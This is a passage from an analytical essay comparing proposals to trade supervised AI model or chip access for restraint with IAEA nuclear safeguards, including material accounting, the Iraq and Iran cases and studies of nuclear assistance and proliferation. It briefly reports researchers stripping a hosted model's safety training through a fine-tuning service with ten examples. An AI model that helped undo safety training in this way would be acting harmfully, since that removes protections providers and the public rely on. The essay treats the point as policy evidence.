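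This version leaves out some reasons why a real leader might keep its word. Customers pay for access, so a company that cuts off a country loses revenue there and may frighten customers elsewhere. The laggard could also use distillation, training its own models on the outputs of the leader's, which would slow the growth of the gap and so preserve the laggard's ability to race. Providers try hard to prevent distillation, but in this bargain it would give the laggard some protection against a broken promise.

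There are more deliberate ways to protect the laggard. It could stop training new models but keep its chips and staff, so that it can restart if the leader cuts it off. The leader could also lend its best model and hand over older ones outright. This would fit one version of the bargain that Stafford and Trager suggest, in which the leader provides all its research up to a certain date. Such measures make the leader's promise more credible but tend to weaken its control over misuse, because it can't supervise the use of anything it hands over, and a laggard with idle chips can quickly become a competitor.

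None of these measures would protect the laggard after the leader reached transformative AI. The laggard could no longer deter the leader by threatening to resume the race, and a leader with an overwhelming advantage could cut off access without fear of punishment. A state that expects this to happen soon has little reason to give up its own programme in exchange for access.

Developers could also slow down without exchanging anything. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities to give safety research time to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models how two companies might do this without government intervention. In the arrangement it studies, the follower always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance past a safety threshold and then pauses until the threshold or the follower catches up. The threshold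 rises steadily as safety research improves. Here the leader holds back, whereas a leader offering access asks the follower to stop.

### What the AI proposals would exchange

Chips are the most developed example of what a leading state might offer. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help its members benefit from AI. He also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would forbid its signatories to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's standards. A state that wanted the chips would have to regulate its largest training runs and keep track of the chips it bought. Exporters would stop selling to a state that stopped complying, but could resume if it complied again.

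The penalty works because chips go out of date. A state that has stockpiled this year's chips will fall behind in a few years or even months unless it can buy newer ones. Chip production is also unusually concentrated. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporters control, while many steps in the production of AI chips depend on one to three companies. The agreement would therefore need the active cooperation of only a few states.

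A buyer can keep using exported chips after deliveries stop. Belfield discusses chips that would slow down or stop working unless a digital certificate was regularly renewed. Such a chip would resemble a supervised account, since the supplier could withdraw access at any time. This would give the supplier more leverage, but the buyer would have the same reason as the laggard to doubt the supplier's promise.

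The same condition could apply to companies. Under Belfield's domestic scheme, a developer that refused oversight could not get the vast number of chips needed to train a leading model. For a developer that only wants to sell a good product, the cost of oversight would be small next to the cost of training. The scheme aims for the same restraint that the substitution effect is supposed to produce, but it offers developers the means to build a model instead of the use of one.

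Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* describes a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI safety at home and prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. They would also share the benefits of AI, partly to compensate one another for the burden of regulation. Compensation motivates states less than necessity does, so this works best for states that had no serious plan to build a leading model.

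Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review other ways to attract members. States could pool money and researchers in a joint laboratory, or distribute AI resources to countries that do not lead in AI. Trager and others propose that an international organisation certify states that meet its standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so states that refused to join would lose customers as well as suppliers. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and can be enforced.

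Monitored access to a model could be part of any of these exchanges. A leading state might lend its allies a model it does not sell to the public and ask them in return to stop dangerous systems from spreading within their borders. It might lend a rival a narrower model, such as one for finding and repairing software flaws, in return for ending a risky project. It could also adjust the terms to how much it trusts the recipient, by lending an older model or limiting how many copies run at once.

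| Arrangement | What the leading side gives | What the other side gives | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager's bargain | Older AI knowledge | No research of its own | Both sides race permanently |
| Belfield's chip agreement | Advanced chips | Regulation and outside monitoring | Exports stop until the state complies |
| Certification, described by Scholefield and colleagues | Trade in AI products | Common standards and limits on trade with outsiders | The state loses certification and trade |
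| Monitored model access | Use of a strong model | An agreed restraint, such as ending a project | The provider closes the accounts |

The penalties in the last three rows are much milder than a permanent race, and the offending state can usually end them by complying again. That seems sensible when monitoring is imperfect, because a false accusation would not destroy the agreement. But milder penalties also do less to deter a single breach. A state could cheat, accept a few months without new chips, and then return to compliance while keeping what it had learned.

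These proposals also differ over whether the most important rival would take part. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which public AI safety institutes could require a pause in development, and they think it would work only if it included both the United States and China. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, because of the general antagonism between the two countries, China's objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could harmonise rules among friendly states and keep some of them from starting unsafe projects, but it would not secure any restraint from the leader's closest rival.

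### When exclusion creates demand elsewhere

Any offer of access in exchange for restraint has to exclude somebody, because access granted regardless of behaviour would give nobody a reason to behave well. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without a governed alternative may move risks elsewhere rather than reduce them. Excluded users turn to unofficial tools, foreign cloud services or providers outside Western regulation, so activity that was at least partly auditable moves to places where hardly anyone can audit it. Hugging Face made the same move when it switched to GLM-5.2.

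Most states cannot afford to compete in training AI models, so their alternative to supervised access is to download an open-weight model. Gomes cites a count of only 39 countries that host public cloud regions, of which only 30 have the specialised chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15 per cent. But governments without the means to train a leading model can still run a smaller open-weight one on ordinary servers and adapt it to their own languages and laws.

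Much of Gomes's evidence concerns chips. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, working under export restrictions, released R1, an open-weight model that it claimed could rival the best proprietary ones at a fraction of the cost. Alternatives were also plentiful, with Hugging Face hosting more than two million public models in 2025. There is similar evidence from offices. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that year, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned.

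The evidence makes displacement plausible, but it doesn't establish how much displacement exclusion causes. Smuggling shows that demand for restricted chips survived the restriction, though a state that can't get a chip may respond differently from one that can't get an account. Public models have multiplied for many reasons, including price and the convenience of running them locally. The office workers had broken their employers' rules, and nothing in the survey suggests that a provider had denied them access. A direct test would compare states that lost access to a model with similar states that kept it, to see which moved to open weights.

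The objection is still serious because a state can have access and remain dissatisfied. Gomes argues that cheap commercial access leaves a country dependent on a foreign platform and sends its data abroad. Supervised access gets its leverage from the provider's power to close the account, but that power also gives a government a reason not to build anything important on that access.

A small calculation shows how this could decide the matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state gets 100 a year from a supervised model and would get 70 from an open-weight one. If the provider cuts it off, it falls back on the open model and also suffers 60 in disruption, which leaves it with 10 for that year. If p is the chance of being cut off:

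Expected value of supervised access = 100 × (1 − p) + 10 × p = 100 − 90p

The state prefers the open model if it thinks p is above one-third. A long notice period could cut the disruption from 60 to 10. Supervised access would then be worth 100 − 40p, and the state would accept it unless it thought p was above three-quarters. A provider could therefore keep more states under supervision by making withdrawal slower and less damaging, but the same notice period would give a state that misuses the model more time to complete the misuse.

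### Replies to the objection

Gomes argues against restriction without alternatives, which partly supports supervised access. Gomes expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep a larger share of activity where auditors could see it. Those who specifically want to avoid oversight would still leave. The earlier distinction between people with a lawful need and committed attackers therefore also applies to whole countries.

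On this view, the remedy for displacement is to make the offer wider and cheaper. That would help with ministries, universities and companies that want AI for ordinary work, but it may not influence a government that wants an independent capability for its own sake. Such a government might accept the access, use it to improve its own programme and continue building. In that case, fewer ordinary users would download an open model, but the offer would have little effect on the race between states.

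For chips, Belfield argues that the incentives to smuggle them, to train models with less computing power and to develop a domestic chip industry already exist under current export controls. An agreement would at least give excluded states a way to regain access, which the controls on China do not. Belfield judged in September 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and that independent production was years if not decades away. DeepSeek's release of R1 four months later weakens the assumption that holding back chips would hold back capable models for as long, though it doesn't refute the judgement about chip production.

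The proposal as a whole depends on leading models continuing to need huge data centres. Belfield expects that they will, but acknowledges that the case for the institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training changed this. Even if Belfield is right, the requirement applies to training a new leading model, not to running an existing one. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of using a system as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A chip agreement could therefore restrain the few states that might train the next leading model and still do almost nothing to limit the many users of the previous one.

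One could also reply that open-weight models are dangerous enough to justify some displacement, because anyone can remove their safeguards. Gomes accepts the danger but points out that hosted models can have the same weakness. Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further, to undo the safety training of one of its hosted models with ten examples and for less than $0.20. The comparison is only partly fair, because a provider, unlike the publisher of a downloaded file, can inspect the examples, close the account or remove the service.

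Gomes proposes keeping weights open and supervising the hardware. Chips would produce verifiable records of what they were running and limit the computing power available for unrecorded work. A state could then have its own copy of a model without depending on a provider's goodwill, which would address the laggard's main worry. But older chips lack these features, and small models already run on consumer computers. Replacing enough hardware to cover much of the world would take years, during which the states most determined to avoid supervision could keep using their existing hardware.

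## How nuclear safeguards exchange access for inspection

Nuclear energy has worked for decades in roughly the way Gomes proposes for AI. A state can own reactors, and even the plants that make their fuel, if it lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it is not using them to make bombs. The inspectors can expose misuse but cannot shut anything down, so other governments have to decide how to respond.

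### Why the same plant can make fuel or a bomb

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a weapon generally needs about 90 per cent. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which separate the two forms by weight. The same centrifuges can produce material for reactor fuel or for weapons, depending on how many times the operator passes the uranium through them.

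Most of the effort in enriching uranium comes early. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If a plant loses none of those 7, it has to remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4 per cent, which leaves 175 in total. At 60 per cent about 12 atoms are left, and at 90 per cent about 8. A state that already has uranium at 60 per cent therefore has very little left to do to reach 90 per cent, and Vindobona's *IAEA Urges Iran* (2025) describes that step as technically the easiest and fastest.

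Plutonium is the other route to a bomb. A running reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, which stays in the highly radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. The separated plutonium can be used in new reactor fuel or in a weapon.

### From Eisenhower's bank to the treaty

In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the United Nations, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electricity, especially in places short of power. He also conceded that the knowledge held by several nations would eventually reach others, possibly all of them, so he expected countries' alternatives to the agency's material to improve whatever the United States did.

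Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author summarise Atoms for Peace as a grand bargain in which nations accepted oversight and limits on weapons in exchange for peaceful technology. Eisenhower asked for less in his speech, and thought it a great virtue of his plan that it could begin before any agreement on a worldwide inspection system. The exchange took shape later, in the IAEA's statute of 1957 and then in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968.

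Three articles of the treaty set out the bargain. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. In Article III, these states accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Every member also promises not to supply them with such material, or with specialised equipment for processing it, unless safeguards apply. Article IV affirms the "inalienable right" of all members to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes in conformity with Articles I and II. It also commits them to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

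This arrangement is much looser than a sale. A state must give inspectors access even if it never buys a reactor, and a perfect record does not entitle it to any particular technology. The obligations are also unequal. The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and accept safeguards only on specified items. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded that the safeguarded items in those three countries remained in peaceful use, which is compatible with a weapons programme at facilities outside safeguards.

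### What inspectors count

Safeguards begin when a state declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and how each plant is laid out. The agency divides the plant into areas where it can measure whatever enters and leaves. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the inventory that a plant must submit, which gives the type, quantity, form and exact location of all its material.

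Nuclear safeguards use a unit called the significant quantity, which the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming it had already built the necessary plants and prepared everything else. The 2001 edition gave goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

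| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 per cent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

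A well-prepared state could make weapon parts from the materials in the first two rows weeks before inspectors were due to detect that the material was missing. Safeguards give much better warning in a country that has only low-enriched uranium and spent fuel.

The plant's operator and the inspectors check for missing material by comparing the amount that should be there with the amount that is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reprocessing plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, takes in 800 kg, ships out 794 kg, and measures 40 kg at the end.

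Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Material unaccounted for = (40 + 800 − 794) − 40 = 6 kg

A shortfall of 6 kg of plutonium is three-quarters of a significant quantity, but it may be only measurement error. The plutonium passes through the plant as solutions and powders, which nobody can measure exactly. The IAEA expects a standard error of 1 per cent when a plant of this type closes its accounts, or 8 kg on a throughput of 800 kg. If inspectors investigate only shortfalls of more than two standard errors, they will raise a false alarm about 2 per cent of the time. But a theft of 8 kg raises the expected shortfall by only one standard error, so it has an 84 per cent chance of staying under the threshold.

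The size of the plant makes an enormous difference:

| Plutonium handled in a year | Standard error | Shortfall that raises an alarm | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 4 kg | 98% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 16 kg | 16% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 160 kg | 3% |

At the largest plant, yearly accounting is hardly more likely to raise an alarm after a theft than when nothing has happened.

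More frequent accounting helps detect a sudden theft. If the 800 kg plant did its accounts every month, the standard error would fall to about 0.67 kg, and a loss of 8 kg in one month would be obvious. A thief could instead take 0.67 kg a month. If the measurement errors were random, they would partly cancel over the year and leave a total error of about 2.3 kg, small enough to reveal the theft. But a scale that always reads slightly high gives the same error every month, and repeating the measurement does not correct it.

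### Seals, visits and conclusions

Because weighing has these limits, inspectors also seal containers and reactor cores and install cameras in storage areas. If a seal is broken, inspectors can no longer rely on the last measurement, although the break doesn't prove that material was diverted. Seals work best on countable items, such as fuel assemblies, none of which should be unaccounted for.

A state could still replace a real item with a dummy, so inspectors measure a random sample. Suppose a store holds 300 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Anyone who wants 8 kg has to empty at least four of them. The IAEA's formula gives the sample needed for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of those four:

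Containers to check = 300 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 132, rounded up

A 50 per cent chance would require only 48. Both figures assume that the inspectors recognise an empty container when they measure it.

Under the standard agreement, inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and at least a week's notice elsewhere. They may also make some visits unannounced. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities. That is an average of about ten days per facility, and the agency's count includes travel and rest.

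In Vienna, analysts compare each state's declarations with the inspectors' findings and with outside information, and draw a conclusion about the state roughly once a year. Krawec describes a database that twice a day collects news reports, scientific articles and social media posts about nuclear activity, which analysts then check by hand. To go undetected, a false declaration has to agree with all of this, including trade data that another government may have volunteered.

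If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

The agency's glossary also lists deterrence, through the risk of early detection, as an objective of safeguards. It assumes that better detection deters more, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". Inspectors can calculate their chance of detecting that 8 kg of plutonium is missing, but they have no comparable figure for how many governments were deterred from taking it.

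### Iraq and the undeclared programme

Iraq belonged to the treaty. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it where Iraq said it was. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including work in other buildings on the Tuwaitha site.

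The earlier inspectors' arithmetic was correct, but their routine access extended only to agreed points in declared facilities, even though Iraq's agreement covered all its nuclear material, declared or not. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason and had to consult the state first. A government with a secret plant could therefore pass every routine inspection.

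Inspection may have deterred Iraq for a while from taking its cheapest route to a bomb. Its safeguarded research reactors used highly enriched uranium, but Iraq spent years on expensive secret enrichment instead of taking this material, which inspectors were counting. Only after invading Kuwait in 1990 did it begin a rushed effort to extract the uranium for a weapon, and the war interrupted that work. If inspections explain why Iraq left the declared material alone until then, the risk of detection protected that material without reducing Iraq's desire for a bomb.

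The IAEA responded with a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary further agreement. States that accept it must report activities that earlier agreements largely left out, such as uranium mining and processing certain nuclear waste. Inspectors can visit more places to look for undeclared material or resolve inconsistencies, and can take environmental samples, in which tiny particles may reveal past enrichment. However, they are not allowed to check everything systematically, and a state can arrange visits in a way that protects commercial secrets.

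The protocol allows the agency to draw a stronger conclusion. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, 131 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol at the end of 2020, including Iran, which was applying its protocol provisionally. For 72 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For the other 59, and for 44 states without a protocol, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared, as would have been the case in Iraq.

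A government with something to hide can refuse to sign a protocol or stop applying one, as Iran did in February 2021. Either step might arouse suspicion, but it does not by itself violate the treaty.

### Fuel without the factory

Most countries with reactors do not need an enrichment plant because they can buy fuel. The supplier keeps the centrifuges and the knowledge of how to build them, much as an AI developer keeps a model's weights and sells access to it. A uranium supplier cannot take back fuel it has delivered, but reactors need new fuel every year or two, so the supplier can still pressure a buyer by threatening to stop deliveries.

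Under a leasing arrangement, the supplier also takes back the spent fuel, which removes its plutonium from the country. Russia fuels Iran's Bushehr power station, and in 2005 the two countries agreed that the spent fuel would return to Russia. Spent fuel has to cool for years before it can be moved safely, so take-back can be slow. According to Yeni Şafak, preparations are under way to transfer Bushehr's spent fuel to dry storage in early 2027.

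A buyer can also renounce the sensitive technology altogether. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its own territory, and the United States may end cooperation if the Emirates breaks that promise. The Emirates may ask for new terms if the United States gives another country in the Middle East a more favourable agreement, which offers it some protection if a neighbour gets a better deal by holding out.

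Buyers worry that the supplier will stop delivering. In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which dominated the uranium enrichment market outside the Soviet bloc, stopped accepting new orders because existing contracts had filled its capacity. Foreign customers who had broken no rules could no longer count on American fuel for their next reactors.

Some European countries had begun joint ventures to enrich uranium before the United States stopped taking new orders. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in 1971, and the French-led consortium Eurodif dates from 1973. The American closure brought them customers and a better argument for expansion. Brazil is stronger evidence that the closure pushed countries to enrich for themselves. Its planned reactors were among those left without a firm American commitment, and in 1975 it signed an agreement with West Germany that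 included enrichment and reprocessing technology. But Brazil also wanted technological independence for its own sake.

The IAEA now keeps a fuel reserve for buyers whose supply fails, which is closer to Eisenhower's bank than anything the agency had before. It opened in Kazakhstan in 2019 with up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. A country with ten such reactors would use it up in less than four months. A state can buy from the reserve if it cannot get fuel on the commercial market and has a clean safeguards record. That condition would not reassure a government that expects to lose its supplier over a safeguards dispute, since the same dispute could disqualify it from using the reserve.

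### Iran and the right to enrich

In the 1970s, Iran's government under the Shah bought an indirect share of about 10 per cent in Eurodif and lent it a billion dollars. Iran cancelled the arrangement after the 1979 revolution, and when it later asked for enriched uranium, France refused. Iranian officials have since cited this as proof that a share in another country's plant is worthless.

Article IV of the treaty does not mention enrichment. Iran argues that the right to peaceful nuclear energy includes it, while the Trump administration has demanded that Iran stop all enrichment. According to Deccan Herald's *Iran Nuclear Talks*, even experts who think Washington has to accommodate Iran's claim consider it a misguided reading of the treaty. The text can support either side, because enrichment for reactor fuel is a peaceful use, but a promise to facilitate exchange does not oblige anyone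 to help with enrichment.

The 2015 nuclear deal was a compromise that worked for a few years. Iran could enrich uranium at home up to 3.67 per cent, with limits on its stock and close inspection. Brundage notes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that the aim was to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, which would leave time to negotiate if it started to build one. The United States, the leader in this bargain, was the first to withdraw the benefits it had offered. It left the deal in 2018 and imposed new sanctions, and Iran, the laggard, then enriched beyond the limit.

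The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that amount would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors had been due to visit it. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that inspectors have never seen the plant and still do not know exactly where it is.

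Brundage concludes from the bombing that trusted inspection can fail to prevent a war. Hardly anybody doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran. But the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and a decision is much harder to verify than the presence of centrifuges. Inspectors can establish what a state has done with its nuclear material, but rival governments will still argue about its intentions.

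When negotiations resumed in February 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, described enrichment as a matter of "independence and dignity" as well as technology and economics. Geo News' *Iran insists on right to enrichment, ready for confidence-building* reported that Iran was willing to discuss the level and purity of enrichment, provided it could enrich on its own soil. A fuel guarantee could ease a government's fear of being cut off, but would do little for one that wants an enrichment plant as a symbol of independence.

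A second war began on 28 February, and by November the safeguards in Iran had largely stopped working. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told its board that the agency had lost track of the enriched uranium at the bombed sites about 18 months earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within one month. In October, Grossi had said there was no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities. As Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out, failing to rule out a diversion is not evidence that one has happened.

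The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in two decades. Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that Britain, France, Germany and the United States proposed the resolution, and that China, Russia and Niger voted against it. China and Russia can veto new sanctions, so the referral had more political than practical effect. This weakens the leverage effect, because a state with powerful friends on the Council that is already under American sanctions has less to lose from another finding against it.

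Iran has also used inspection as leverage. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that a deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. Iran's security chief also repeated that the enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that talks with the United States had stalled over the stockpile by 21 November.

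The Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel, was the only Iranian nuclear facility that inspectors could still visit. Fuel supply and inspection have survived two wars there, at a plant where a foreign supplier can meet Iran's civilian need. But Iran gives up little by letting inspectors into a plant that runs on foreign fuel, and its cooperation there reveals almost nothing about its plans for the uranium that inspectors cannot find.

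## Whether nuclear assistance reduced or encouraged weapons programmes

Bushehr is only one case, so it cannot show how nuclear help affects the spread of weapons in general. Political scientists have used records from most of the world's countries since about 1950 to test whether those that received civilian help were more likely to try to build a bomb. Their findings conflict, largely because they count different things as help. They also compare countries by how much help they received rather than how strictly they were inspected, so their results bear mainly on premise 5, that access does not help forbidden work more than it restrains it.

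### Help that suppliers thought harmless

Fuhrmann (2009) argued in *Spreading Temptation* that civilian nuclear help leads to weapons. He collected more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one state promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced threats to their security. This was true even of help that suppliers usually considered harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

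The article grew out of Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, which explained why he expected this. People in civilian programmes learn to handle radioactive materials, make fuel and run reactors, and a weapons programme needs the same skills. The Soviet Union is thought to have trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists, and it completed a research reactor at Yongbyon in 1965. North Korea built another reactor itself in the 1980s, and that reactor produced the plutonium for its 2006 nuclear test.

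Fuhrmann also thought that assistance makes states more willing to seek a bomb, because it creates a corps of scientists and officials who know how to go further and may want to. South Africa began work on enrichment and on supposedly peaceful nuclear explosives in the 1960s, with American assistance, and turned to weapons in the 1970s. Its policymakers later attributed the weapons programme to a "technological can-do mentality", though South Africa was also increasingly isolated and worried about Cuban troops in neighbouring Angola. If Fuhrmann is right about willingness, the danger goes beyond the assistance effect, because an offer of access would also lead people to want to misuse AI when they had not wanted to before.

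To test this, Fuhrmann followed each country year by year and dropped it from the data once its weapons programme began, so that he counted only the help that came first. He used an existing dataset on other suspected causes of proliferation, such as industrial capacity and rivalries with other states. However, researchers disagree about when programmes started, which affects whether help came first. One list dates the start of Iraq's programme to 1982 and another to 1973. French and Italian cooperation with Iraq dates from 1974 and 1975, so it came before the programme on the first list and after it on the second. Fuhrmann ran his tests with both lists and reported robust support for his argument.

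A count of agreements is also a rough measure of help, because an agreement on nuclear power counts whether or not the recipient ends up with a working power station. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed such agreements and never began building a power reactor.

In *Correspondence*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) debated the article in the journal that had published it. One of the critics, Matthew Kroenig, had linked proliferation to a much narrower kind of help, counting only sensitive assistance, which includes enrichment or reprocessing technology and bomb designs. Six suppliers gave such help to twelve countries, and these countries were more likely than others to acquire nuclear weapons. France, for example, helped Israel from the late 1950s with a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

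Kroenig's study includes only twelve recipients, and some of their suppliers did not object to their building a bomb. In the early 1980s, for example, China gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few weapons. Since such suppliers were hardly trying to keep their help peaceful, the result is better evidence about what production technology can do than about whether supervision can keep it from being used for weapons.

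Besides carrying out inspections, the IAEA provides technical help in fields from medicine to uranium mining. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) credit Brown and Kaplow with pointing out that a state interested in the bomb can therefore get technology from sources other than nuclear-capable governments. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Brown and Kaplow studied the agency's technical cooperation from 1972 to 2000. Projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were associated with weapons programmes in all four of their statistical models. When they included these projects, bilateral aid was no longer statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain any remaining association.

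This weakens Fuhrmann's claim about innocuous help without refuting it. A country that signs many bilateral agreements probably also takes part in many IAEA projects, so the effects of the two are hard to separate statistically. Governments also propose their own IAEA projects, and one considering a bomb has an obvious reason to ask for help with uranium rather than crop breeding.

### Power stations without bombs

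Nicholas Miller reached a very different conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He looked at whether a country had a power reactor in operation or under construction, and ignored agreements and research reactors. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had such a reactor and never pursued nuclear weapons. Pursuit here means important steps towards a weapon, such as a cabinet decision or work on technology that has no other use. The energy programme came before the pursuit of weapons in only five countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan). Of these, only Argentina already had a working power reactor when the pursuit began, and historians dispute whether it ever intended to build a bomb.

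The 28 countries are weaker evidence than they first seem. Seven inherited their reactors at independence, mostly from the Soviet Union, and four never finished building theirs. Three of the rest, Sweden, Romania and Yugoslavia, appear on another list of weapons programmes, though Miller's source classes them as having only explored the idea. Still, countries with nuclear power can clearly show restraint for decades, even when they have dangerous neighbours, as Finland and Japan do.

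Miller then compared how likely countries with and without nuclear power were to start a weapons programme in a given year between 1954 and 2000. The last column is calculated from his percentages.

| Power reactors | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
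| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Countries with operating reactors had a slightly lower risk of starting a weapons programme than countries without them. When reactors under construction are also counted, countries with an energy programme had two and a half times the risk of those without one. But both comparisons rest on the same 15 decisions to start a weapons programme. If those decisions were unrelated to nuclear power and fell at random across all the country-years, four or more would land in the bottom row of the table about 11 per cent of the time.

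Richer and more industrial countries are both more likely to have reactors and more capable of building bombs. Miller allowed for this in his statistical models, and in some he also allowed for the type of government, openness to trade, rivalries, recent military disputes and alliances with nuclear powers. In seven of his nine main models, countries with energy programmes were less likely to pursue weapons, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of them. He deliberately left out treaty membership and nuclear assistance because an energy programme might lead to proliferation through them, and allowing for them would have hidden the effect he was looking for.

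When he controlled for wealth and industry and counted reactors under construction, countries with an energy programme had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme. For a country with a yearly risk of 0.20 per cent, this raises the chance of starting one within twenty years from 3.9 to 5.5 per cent. In the same model, basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

With so few programmes, the data could easily miss a real effect. If an operating reactor doubled the yearly risk of starting a programme, one would expect two or three of the 15 starts in countries with such a reactor, but chance would leave one or none there about 24 per cent of the time. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. His better argument is that the people who feared nuclear energy expected a large effect, and most of his estimates are small and negative.

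Success at building a bomb is harder still to compare, because the apparent advantage of having an energy programme depends heavily on how North Korea is classified. Since 1954, four of the nine countries that pursued weapons with an energy programme acquired them (44 per cent), as did three of the eight without one (38 per cent). The eight include North Korea, although an international consortium briefly worked on power reactors there in the early 2000s. Moving it to the other group changes the success rates to 50 and 29 per cent.

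Later checks on this kind of research give little reason for confidence in any single result. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell retested the factors identified in earlier statistical studies and found that most did not reliably explain which countries sought weapons. Miller counts more than thirty such factors in the literature, far too many to distinguish using evidence from only 15 or so programmes.

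### Suspicion and sanctions

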